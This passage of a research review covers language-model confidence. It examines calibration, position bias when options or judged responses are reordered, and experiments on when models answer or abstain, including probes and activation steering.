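Still, the ratings had some value. In a small side experiment, GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times. Taking the most common answer gave 73.1% accuracy, and weighting each answer by its rating gave 78.3%.

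The correlation of 0.135 may not hold for current frontier models, because most of the 30 models tested have 14 billion parameters or fewer and none is close to the frontier. Token confidence is also an imperfect standard for judging a model's rating, because it includes any extra probability the model gives an option for its position. If the rating reflected only the evidence, a strong position effect would weaken the correlation even though the rating was the better guide. Zhang and colleagues didn't reorder the options, so we can't tell from their data whether the weak correlation comes from position effects or from poor ratings.

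### The same answer from the model and from the user

Chat models differ from base models in their training and in their format, which marks each piece of text as coming from the user or the model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measured the two effects separately in six open models on MMLU. Instruction tuning was the main cause of the increase in the calibration error of token confidence, raising it by 13.1 percentage points on average, while the chat format added another 2.7.

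The format had a larger effect when the researchers asked for confidence in a particular answer. They placed each of a question's four options, one at a time, in either the model's earlier reply or the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many percentage points confidence rose when the answer appeared as the model's own.

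| Model | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Seven-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Every model was more confident in an answer when it was presented as the model's own. Model size doesn't predict the effect well, as Llama 3.1 70B had a very small increase on two of the measures and Qwen3 30B had some of the largest increases. The six open models also showed the effect on maths problems and on questions about common misconceptions, with average increases of 8 to 20 points.

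Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed that models find their own answers more plausible. That could be harmless, since a model tends to produce answers it considers likely. But that tendency can't explain the difference here, because the answer is the same in both versions and three of the four options are wrong. The researchers had written the answers into the model's side of the conversation, so the model hadn't even chosen them.

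They call this "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident. That is reasonable, but one prompt asks about "your answer" after an exchange of messages, while the other asks about "the answer" in a single message. Some of the increase could come from the wording or the extra turn.

If the effect is real, it matters most for arbitrary picks. A model with no evidence might choose the first option only because it favors that position, and seeing the answer as its own could then raise its confidence in it. This remains a hypothesis, since the experiment supplied the answers instead of letting the models pick. ConfidenceBench suggests the effect has a limit, because its models stated their confidence right after their own answer letter, and strong models still reported 25% on unknowable questions.

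Models state lower confidence in an answer when it is presented as the user's, but their confidences for the four options still add up to well over 100%.

### Which models make which errors

ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* all measured confidence without checking whether the model's pick depended on the order of the options. Their results concern errors in the number, and a model could make any of these errors with or without a position bias.

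Overconfidence is the most common problem when models report their confidence in a guess, and it is worst in small models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that reported confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy in the models it tested. Gemma 3 4B was right on 15.7% of questions, and its reported confidence had a calibration error of 0.783, compared with 0.497 for its token confidence. Overconfidence was worst when accuracy was low and the token probabilities were spread out, a sign that the model was uncertain.

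Frontier models vary more. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on research questions. GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried among other material. A strong model can still be overconfident, and its maker's training choices may affect this as much as its ability does.

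Underconfidence is rarer than overconfidence and mostly appears in strong models. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four ConfidenceBench categories. On the unknowable questions, even models as weak as Flash-Lite were underconfident, so the error there depends more on the question than on the model. Underconfidence usually leads to little more than some unnecessary checking by the user.

Both small and large models often repeat the same confidence values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on a test of film-review sentiment. It gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers, so a user can't rank those answers by confidence.

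Part of the bunching comes from how the question is asked. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely a statement was, given new information. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of extreme answers by 6.5 to 39 percentage points in all 15 configurations, which included recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models judged statements rather than their own answers, but the result suggests that a single number leaves out some of the doubt a model can express.

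A model's stated confidence can rank its answers usefully even when the probabilities are too high or too low. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it expected to have at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. It then attempted 87 of them, and its probabilities predicted which ones it would settle with an AUROC of 0.714, well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

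The order of models' confidence is unreliable, though. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* compared pairs of questions in which one was logically easier, such as naming the country where something happened rather than the city. Models gave the easier question lower confidence 31% of the time, and common calibration methods did not reduce these errors.

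## Studies that record confidence and answer order together

Very few studies have recorded both confidence and answer order on the same questions, although this is the only way to find out whether a model is less confident in the answers that change when the options are reordered.

### Torn between the top two options

In their 2023 paper on option order, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of questions with the options in up to ten random orders. The gap between best and worst accuracy ranged from about 13 to 75 percentage points. A later version of the paper added a Llama 2 model, which raised the largest gap to 85 points.

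These gaps are far larger than those in newer audits, partly because of how Pezeshkpour and Hruschka calculated them. The best score counts a question as correct if the model answers it correctly in at least one order, while the worst score requires a correct answer in every order. A model that guessed at random on four-option questions would be right in at least one of ten orders on 94% of questions and in all ten on almost none, giving a gap of about 94 points. The published gaps therefore show that answers were unstable, but random variation could account for some of that instability.

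Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that a model's answer changes when it is uncertain which of its top two or three options is right and their order influences its choice. To test for this uncertainty, they asked GPT-4 to rank the options. On commonsense questions, the right answer was in its top two 95% of the time. When they kept only those two options, its accuracy stayed at 84%, the same as with the full list. Roughly two thirds of its errors were therefore wrong choices between its top two.

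The researchers also asked the models whether more than one option could be "a highly probable answer". The models answered yes on over 94% of the questions whose answers changed with the order of the options. This is weak evidence, because the paper doesn't report how often they answered yes when the answer was stable, and a model that answered yes to nearly every question would produce the same figure.

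The 2024 version of the paper has a better test, which uses GPT-4's token probabilities. On all five sets of questions, GPT-4 gave its chosen option a higher probability when reordering never changed the answer. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then measured how scattered each question's answers were over ten orders, using entropy, which is zero if the answer never changes and rises as the answers spread out. Its rank correlation with token confidence in the original order was between −0.45 and −0.70. A single reading of GPT-4's token confidence was thus a fair guide to how unstable an answer would be. (They didn't resend the unchanged prompt, so part of the scatter may be ordinary randomness, which also grows with doubt.)

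GPT-4 had almost no general preference for any position. Its average token probability varied between positions by about half a percentage point on three of the five sets and by 3 points on the other two. Its answers still changed when the options were reordered, which suggests that the position it favoured depended on the question.

Token confidence is a poor sign of bias when the bias itself inflates it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, asked a small Llama 2 chat model whether film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It was right on every positive review but on only 15% of the negative ones. A test on positive reviews alone would have shown high confidence and perfect accuracy. The model still favoured B when the meanings of the letters were swapped and when B was listed first, so it was following the letter. With P and N as the letters, it correctly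 classified 75% of the positive reviews and 96% of the negative ones.

### One planted flaw, two orders

The most detailed recent study is *Tampered ML*, in which Ebadian and colleagues tested whether models can judge research plans. They used Claude models to reconstruct experiment proposals from 981 machine learning papers and then add one methodological flaw to a copy of each proposal. For instance, the flaw might give one method more tuning than the method it was compared with, or let test data leak into training. A typical proposal had about 1,050 words, and a typical edit changed 2% of them.

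This produced 1,858 pairs after the researchers removed those that were easy for a panel of models. The researchers gave each model every pair in both orders and asked it to pick the sounder proposal. Reviewers with graduate training checked a sample, and the researchers estimate from it that 86% of the pairs are valid. In the others, the tampered proposal may be no worse than the original, so some flips in the models' choices between orders probably come from pairs with no clear right answer.

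Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs, and its accuracy in each order was between 86% and 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in both orders on 43% of pairs, and its accuracy in each order was about 66%. With two options, a model that is right in exactly one order has flipped its answer, and Opus 4.6 did this on 871 pairs (47%).

Opus 4.6 had some ability to find the flaws, since it was wrong both times on only about 10% of the pairs. A model choosing at random would be wrong both times on 25%, although its flip rate would be similar, at 50% compared with 47%.

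*Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives a way to separate random variation from position bias, using how often a model flips, meaning that it picks a different response when the order is swapped. If a model picks a given response with probability $p$ in each order, independently, it flips with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. If it ignores content and picks the first response with probability $q$, it flips with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is at least 50%. A flip rate of 47% is therefore ambiguous by itself. The direction of the flips is more informative. When a model in *Tampered ML* was right in only one order, the sound proposal usually came first in that order.

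In every model with adjustable reasoning effort, both-orders accuracy rose as the model wrote more, though with diminishing returns. But Opus 5 at its lowest effort matched or beat most other models at their highest.

### Confidence in the same correct answer

The models also rated their confidence as HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW. Ebadian and colleagues compared the ratings between the two orders, using only pairs that a model had judged correctly in both. Several models were less confident and reasoned for longer when the sound proposal came second. The effect was strongest in the Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5 and much weaker in GPT-5.4. Confidence moved the other way on at most 4.4% of pairs for any of the models compared.

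Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence HIGH on every pair, which makes its ratings useless for this comparison. If it also did so on the 258 pairs where its answer flipped, the ratings did not predict those flips either.

Longer reasoning could itself have lowered the models' confidence. Ebadian and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the drop, because five models also reasoned longer on pairs where their rating stayed the same. The three-level rating scale weakens this argument because it hides small changes. A model whose confidence fell from 95% to 85% might well have answered HIGH both times.

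A bonus for whichever proposal comes first could explain the drop in confidence. Even when the evidence is strong enough for the sound proposal to win in both orders, it wins by a smaller margin when it comes second, because the other proposal gets the bonus. This would lower the reported confidence only if that confidence includes the bonus, so the result is some evidence that reported confidence can reflect position as well as content.

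### Flips that are not blind guesses

A model might get a pair right in one order just because it favours the first slot. To test this, the researchers took each pair that a model got right in only one order and gave Claude Opus 4.7 the model's reasoning from that order, along with a description of the planted flaw. The reasoning passed only if it matched the description on which element was changed, what the change was and why it was harmful.

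| Model | Pairs on which the answer flipped | Flips where the reasoning named the planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 89.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 92.0% |

The flaw was named in the reasoning for 85.5% of 8,781 flips across 19 models. Nearly all the rest contained a different objection to the right part of the proposal, and only eight contained no objection to the flawed proposal. Two other models rechecked 80 of the passing cases; one agreed on 79 and the other on 73.

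A model that names the flaw may not have chosen because of it, since a model inclined to pick the first proposal could look for faults in the second. But a model would be unlikely to identify the exact 2% of the text that had changed, and explain correctly why the change mattered, without some understanding of the flaw. These flips are therefore very different from the kiosk case, where the model has no information on which to base a choice.

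The audit covered only the order that each model got right. There are examples from the other order, but no count. In one example, when the sound proposal came first, a model said that leaving certain failures out of a win rate "raises a red flag". When the sound proposal came second, the model praised the same omission for dealing "perfectly" with a problem.

This rules out the simplest tie-breaking account, in which a model rates the options as equal and picks one by position. A more careful version could still hold, in which the model detects the flaw in both orders but gives it so little weight that a bonus for the first position outweighs it. The win-rate example is harder to explain this way, because the same feature counted against a proposal in one order and in its favour in the other. The evidence itself changed with the order, which the evidence-plus-bonus account doesn't allow.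 Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed proposal first distorts how a model then judges the sound one. Counting how often models detect the flaw in the order they get wrong would help to decide between these explanations.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) also reports results that are hard to explain with a fixed bonus. It tested JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each option and writes no text, on pairs of statements from two political science studies. JEV leaned towards the second statement by about 3.6 percentage points in one study and had almost no lean in the other, yet swapping the order changed its choice on nearly the same share of pairs, 8.8% and 8.5%. Few of those changes can be random, since repeating 493 requests changed only 1.4% of the answers. Order affected JEV's choices in both studies, but the favoured position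 depended on the question.

### Does low confidence warn of a flip?

*Tampered ML* can't show whether models are less confident about pairs on which their choice flips with the order, because its confidence comparison leaves out every such pair. Researchers who use models as judges often assume that they are. These researchers commonly have the model judge each pair in both orders, and they record a tie if the verdicts disagree. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the field, takes such a disagreement to mean that the model can't confidently tell the two responses apart.

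*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a direct test in which JEV and a range of language models judged 1,850 pairs of responses in both orders. Of these pairs, 1,500 came from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 350 came from JudgeBench, which is harder and focuses on correctness. The language models had to state a probability for each response without explaining their choice, and the larger probability counts as their confidence.

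The first two columns of figures below are published counts. The last two compare the flips with the number of pairs a judge rated above and below 90% in the first order. These are approximate because a few replies were invalid.

| Judge | Flips | Flips made at 90% confidence or more | Flip rate at 90% or more | Flip rate below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 0 | 0% | 9% |
| JEV | 95 | 3 | 0.2% | 17% |
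| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45 | 7 | 0.4% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 111 | 18 | 1.5% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77 | 40 | 2.4% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 208 | 80 | 5.9% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152 | 98 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 187 | 131 | 7.9% | 29% |

Every judge in the table flipped much less often when it was confident, so low confidence is a sign that a flip is more likely. High confidence is a much more reliable guide for some judges than for others. GPT-6 Astra never flipped at 90% confidence or more, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made over half of its flips at that level and Qwen3.5 made 70% of its flips there. A flip by either of those two judges therefore does not mean that its confidence was low.

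GPT-6 Astra was better at choosing which answers to be less confident about. It gave at least 90% confidence on about 87% of the pairs, compared with 90% for Qwen3.5 and 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so avoiding high numbers doesn't fully explain the difference.

The 70% figure for Qwen3.5 can also make its confidence look less informative than it was. The model was highly confident on nine pairs in ten, so most of its flips would have been confident ones even if its confidence had carried no information. It flipped on 7.9% of the pairs where it was highly confident and 29% of the others, so its confidence was still somewhat informative.

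JEV flipped less often when it was more confident, as a near-tie account would predict. It flipped on 46% of the pairs where its confidence was below 60%, and the rate fell steadily to 1.5% where its confidence was just below 90%. Li and colleagues also gave it 100 prompts with four responses each, showing the responses in four rotated orders. Its choice changed on 13 prompts, and its average confidence was below 56% on each of them.

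### Confident flips

A flip from high confidence requires a large order effect. Suppose a judge prefers one response with 90% confidence, then prefers the other after the swap. The log-odds must have moved by more than 2.2, so the bonus in the evidence-plus-bonus model must be more than 1.1. If the bonus were that large on every pair, the judge would flip whenever the evidence alone supported less than about 75% confidence.

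Qwen3.5 may have a strong bonus for the first position that also inflates its stated probability. That would explain both its confidence and the direction of its flips, since in 167 of 187 flips it picked whichever response came first both times. Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't fit as well, because its flips favoured the first response on RewardBench by 22 to 10 but the second on JudgeBench by 37 to 8. No single bonus can account for both results.

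Random variation was probably a minor cause. When Li and colleagues reran 48 of the examples twice in the same order, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each changed one verdict out of 96, and GPT-6 Astra changed none.

A model can be highly confident, give the same answer in both orders, and still be wrong. GPT-6 Astra's answer differed from the benchmark's on 52 pairs where its confidence was at least 90%, and swapping the order changed none of those answers. Some of the benchmark's answers to these pairs are themselves wrong, so not all 52 are model errors.

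The results depend on the setting. The reasoning models ran mostly at low effort and could not write out an argument, unlike the models in *Tampered ML*. Most of the pairs were fairly easy for the strongest judges, so there were only 23 flips to analyse for GPT-6 Astra. The task was to compare two written responses, which usually differ in some way that gives a reason to choose one. None of these studies recorded both confidence and order on questions that nobody could answer, such as the colour of the kiosk.

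### Predicting flips in smaller models

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tried to predict from a model's first verdict whether swapping the order of the two responses would change it. They tested three Qwen3 models and one Llama model, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 534 response pairs from JudgeBench. Each model wrote brief reasoning, then a confidence from 0 to 100, then its verdict. Swapping the responses changed 31% to 50% of the verdicts. In a separate check on 100 verdicts, repeating the original order changed none, while swapping the responses changed 19 to 47, depending on the model.

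The researchers scored each predictor by AUROC, which here measures how well the predictor separated pairs that flip from pairs that don't. One predictor used the logit margin, which is the difference between the scores of the two possible verdicts and so corresponds to token confidence. Another combined this margin with the stated confidence, the response lengths and the verdict itself. A third was a linear probe, a simple classifier they trained on the model's internal activations just before the verdict.

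| Model | Logit margin | Combined predictor | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.518 | 0.508 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.657 | 0.668 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.743 | 0.776 | 0.850 |

Token confidence was barely better than chance at predicting flips for the Llama model, but fairly useful for Qwen3-8B. Shaik and colleagues don't report how well stated confidence predicted flips on its own, but it can't have helped much for Llama, since the combined predictor that included it was also close to chance.

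The probe did better for all four models. It also worked on a second set of 1,802 comparisons without retraining, with AUROCs from 0.685 to 0.853. The models' activations therefore contain information about whether order will matter that their confidence doesn't fully reflect. Shaik and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the models use the information. People without access to a model's activations can't use the probe.

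The format may have made confidence look worse than it is. The models stated their confidence before the verdict, and the logit margin was taken after the reasoning, when a model may have already settled on an answer. The combined predictor was also linear, so it could have missed nonlinear patterns.

When swapping the order of a pair changed the verdict, the first verdict matched the benchmark's answer 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. When the verdict stayed the same, it matched 60% to 69% of the time. For small models on hard comparisons, a verdict that doesn't change after a swap is more likely to be right, but it is still wrong about a third of the time.

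## Experiments on answering or abstaining

The judges in the order-swapping studies had to pick a response even when their confidence was low. A model that is allowed to abstain can do so in such cases, but will not necessarily.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether confidence guides a model's choice to answer or abstain. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, which are no longer current, without a chain of thought. They first measured the models' confidence, then let the models abstain, then altered the activations of one model, and finally told the models how confident they had to be before answering.

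### Measuring confidence before allowing abstention

The test used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each with the right answer and three wrong ones that ranged from similar to unrelated. One question is who won an engineering award in 2010, and its options are three people's names and "Golden Gate". A model can rule out "Golden Gate" even if it can't identify the winner, so these questions usually contain more clues to the answer than the kiosk question does.

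In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. Their token confidence was much too high, so Kumaran and colleagues divided the logits by a constant fitted on 1,000 other questions. The constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek. In a separate call, they showed each model its own answer and asked for a rating on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Nothing in this phase mentioned abstaining, so neither measure could simply reflect a decision to abstain.

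The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and added that "It's better to be safe than sorry". (Every question did have a correct answer.)

| Model | Accuracy when it had to choose | Questions on which it abstained | Accuracy on the questions it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
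| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% |

The last column follows from the published shares of right and wrong answers. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen, which don't match those shares.)

All four models were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer, but they also gave many fewer right answers. GPT-4o gave 637 right and 363 wrong answers when it had to choose, and 300 right and 134 wrong when it could abstain. Abstaining removed 337 right answers and 229 wrong ones. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, GPT-4o would have scored 274 when it had to choose and 166 when it could abstain. DeepSeek and Qwen would also have scored lower with the option to abstain, and Gemma would have scored two points higher.

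The cautious prompt probably explains much of this, but it didn't work on every model. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions and the researchers left it out, so their results describe models that use an abstention option when given one.

### The implicit threshold

Kumaran and colleagues modelled the chance of abstaining as a logistic function of the token confidence $C$ from the first phase and the question's difficulty $D$:

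$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$D$ is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the options shuffled, that got the question right, so a higher value means an easier question. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. The sum in brackets is zero at that point, so

$$C_{50} = -\frac{\beta_0 + \beta_D D}{\beta_C}$$

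DeepSeek's fitted values were $\beta_0 = 4.364$, $\beta_C = -5.461$ and $\beta_D = -0.481$. For a question of average difficulty, with $D = 0.65$, its threshold is 4.05 divided by 5.46, or 74%. DeepSeek shifts gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises. By the same formula, it abstains 79% of the time at 50% confidence and 30% of the time at 90%.

The threshold was about 38% for Gemma and 68% for Qwen. The paper reports 77% for GPT-4o, but its coefficients for a statistical model with confidence as the only predictor give 56%.

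The researchers compared confidence with three other possible influences on GPT-4o's decisions: the question's difficulty, features of its wording, and how closely Wikipedia text matched it. Confidence had about ten times the standardised effect of any of the others. But confidence alone fitted the decisions only loosely, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.106, where 1 is a perfect fit.

A position preference may lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise decline. Kumaran and colleagues note that shuffling the options changed accuracy and confidence, but they didn't test whether it changed the decision to abstain. Suppose four options are tied for Gemma apart from any effect of position. Without a slot bonus, its token confidence is 25%, and its fitted formula gives a 68% chance of abstaining on a question of average difficulty. If a bonus of 1 for the first slot remains after the calibration,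 token confidence rises to 47.5% and the chance of abstaining falls to 38%.

The abstention option was also always last, at number 5. A preference for or against the last option would move the threshold, but it wouldn't explain why the models abstained more as their confidence fell. In the Korean social-bias test, models switched between abstaining and answering on some items when the options were reordered.

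### Steering Gemma's activations

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because something else affects both. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues therefore intervened on Gemma's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the network processes a token.

The researchers took 25 correct answers for which Gemma gave its best option a much higher probability than abstaining, and 25 for which the margin was small. They subtracted the average activations of the small-margin group from those of the large-margin group to get a "high-confidence" direction. The two groups had roughly the same mix of chosen slots, so the direction shouldn't simply encode a preference for one slot. The researchers then added a small multiple of this direction, or of its opposite, to the activations at the end of the prompt on 500 other questions.

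Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest low-confidence steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% under low-confidence steering to 53.7% under high-confidence steering. If Gemma's answers otherwise stayed the same, the extra answers it gave under high-confidence steering compared with low-confidence steering were right about 51% of the time. The questions it withheld under low-confidence steering were therefore only slightly more likely to be ones it would get wrong than the questions it still answered.

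Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model uses its confidence. The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma used greedy decoding, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than every real answer. The measured shift is a change in the gap between those probabilities, so it was bound to predict abstention. The experiment shows that the direction causes abstention, but it can't clearly separate confidence in an answer from a general inclination to answer.

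### Thresholds set by instruction

In the fourth phase, the researchers prompted the models to privately estimate their chance of being right and to answer only if it exceeded a threshold. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

The first version of this prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show that it can follow such a threshold with suitable wording, but a user couldn't count on the same behaviour from an ordinary prompt.

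All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their token confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they would answer. In GPT-4o, confidence and the instructed threshold affected the decision to answer about equally.

The models didn't apply the thresholds exactly. A model with 80% confidence should answer until the threshold passes 80%. At average difficulty, the fitted coefficients put the switch to abstaining at about 62% for Gemma, 70% for Qwen and 96% for DeepSeek. (The paper gives 54%, 67% and 76% because it leaves the difficulty term out of this calculation.) For GPT-4o, the paper gives about 46%. Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4o were therefore more cautious than instructed, while DeepSeek was less cautious. These comparisons use calibrated token confidence, which may differ from the private judgment that the prompt asked for.

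### The decision-truth gap

In this experiment, reported confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token confidence. But adding it to token confidence improved the prediction of abstention in all four models.

In June 2026, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, followed this up with a new procedure. A model answers a question and rates its confidence. In a later call, it sees the question and its own answer again and chooses between committing, which would show the answer to a user, and abstaining. The paper compares how well confidence predicts two things, the model's decision and whether the answer is right:

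$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first AUROC is the chance that an answer the model gives has higher confidence than one it withholds. The second is the usual AUROC, which compares the confidence of right and wrong answers in the same way. A positive decision-truth gap means confidence predicts the model's decision to answer or abstain better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

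Kumaran tested four models without reasoning on four-option SimpleQA questions and on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models gave their confidence both on the ten-step verbal scale and as a number from 0 to 100.

| Test and model | Gap, verbal scale | Gap, number from 0 to 100 | Gap, token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
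| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The gap on the verbal scale ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 and was always larger than the gap for token confidence, which ranged from −0.06 to +0.14. Gemma 4 had almost no gap on the numerical scale on MMLU-Pro because 98.6% of its ratings were 100.

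The pattern also held without the warning in the standard prompt, which was the same kind as in the earlier experiment. Removing the warning reduced GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the verbal gap stayed above 0.05 in seven of the eight combinations of model and test.

### Could a threshold explain the gap?

Kumaran acknowledges that one would expect a positive gap if reported confidence were an ordinary estimate of correctness and the model abstained whenever that estimate fell below a threshold.

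Suppose a perfectly calibrated model rates 100 answers at 80% and another 100 at 40%, and abstains on the second hundred. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71, because 20 of the answers rated 80% are wrong and 40 of those rated 40% are right. The gap of 0.29 is larger than any in the table, even though this model's confidence reflects only its chance of being right.

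To test this rival explanation, Kumaran used token confidence as a proxy for the model's evidence about the answer. A regression predicted each model's reported confidence from its token confidence, and the residual was the difference between the reported and predicted values. Kumaran argues that if reported confidence were the same evidence plus random noise, the residual should predict neither abstention nor correctness.

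On the verbal scale, the residual predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When reported confidence was instead removed from token confidence, the residual predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Kumaran concludes that part of reported confidence is related to the model's readiness to commit to an answer and unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

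The argument has a weak point. In the rival account as the paper states it, the model abstains when the noisy rating itself falls below the threshold, so noise that lowers the rating makes abstention more likely. The noise would then predict abstention but not correctness, just as the residual did.

The rating and the decision come from separate calls, so random noise that affected only the rating couldn't predict the decision. The two must share something stable, but it could be a mistaken estimate of correctness. If a wrong name looks familiar to a model, for example, the model might rate the answer higher and also stand by it. The residual analysis can't distinguish such a mistake from a readiness to commit. The rating and decision prompts are also very similar, since both show the question and the model's previous answer and ask for an assessment. Token confidence comes from a prompt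 without that answer, which could make it agree less with the later decision.

Coarse ratings also bias the residual's AUROC for correctness downward. If two answers both get the top rating, subtracting the part of the rating that token confidence predicts leaves a lower residual for the answer with higher token confidence, which is the one more likely to be right. The extreme case is Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro, which were nearly all 100. Their residual had an AUROC of 0.215, although the ratings themselves predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran treats values below 0.5 on the verbal scale as strong evidence against the rival reading, but coarse ratings may have produced some of them.

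The same arithmetic makes it harder for the residual to predict abstention, because a model tends to abstain on answers with low token confidence. The residual still predicted abstention, which makes this half of the result more convincing. Reported confidence and the decision to abstain share something that token confidence does not capture, but it is still unclear what.

### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the procedure with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B with thinking on, Kimi K2 Think and gpt-oss-120b. They answered questions from SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA (difficult graduate-level questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions, asked without listed options).

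The gap on the verbal scale was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. Ratings with a positive gap were sometimes still useful for predicting correctness. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-120b's ratings predicted its decisions with an AUROC of 0.96 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.77, a gap of 0.19.

The rival interpretation is harder to test in these models. Kumaran could get token confidence for only seven of the 16 combinations, and in four of those it separated right from wrong answers less well than reported confidence did. Token confidence measured after a chain of thought reflects little of the original doubt, so removing it from the ratings takes out only part of the evidence about correctness. The models also saw their earlier reasoning both when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to commit, so a convincing-sounding argument could have influenced both.

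### Activations before the decision

Kumaran also looked for signs of the decision inside the two Gemma models. He trained two linear probes on activations from just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, one to predict the later decision and the other to predict whether the answer is right.

| Model | AUROC for the later decision | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.95 | 0.64 |
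| Gemma 4 31B | 0.94 | 0.66 |

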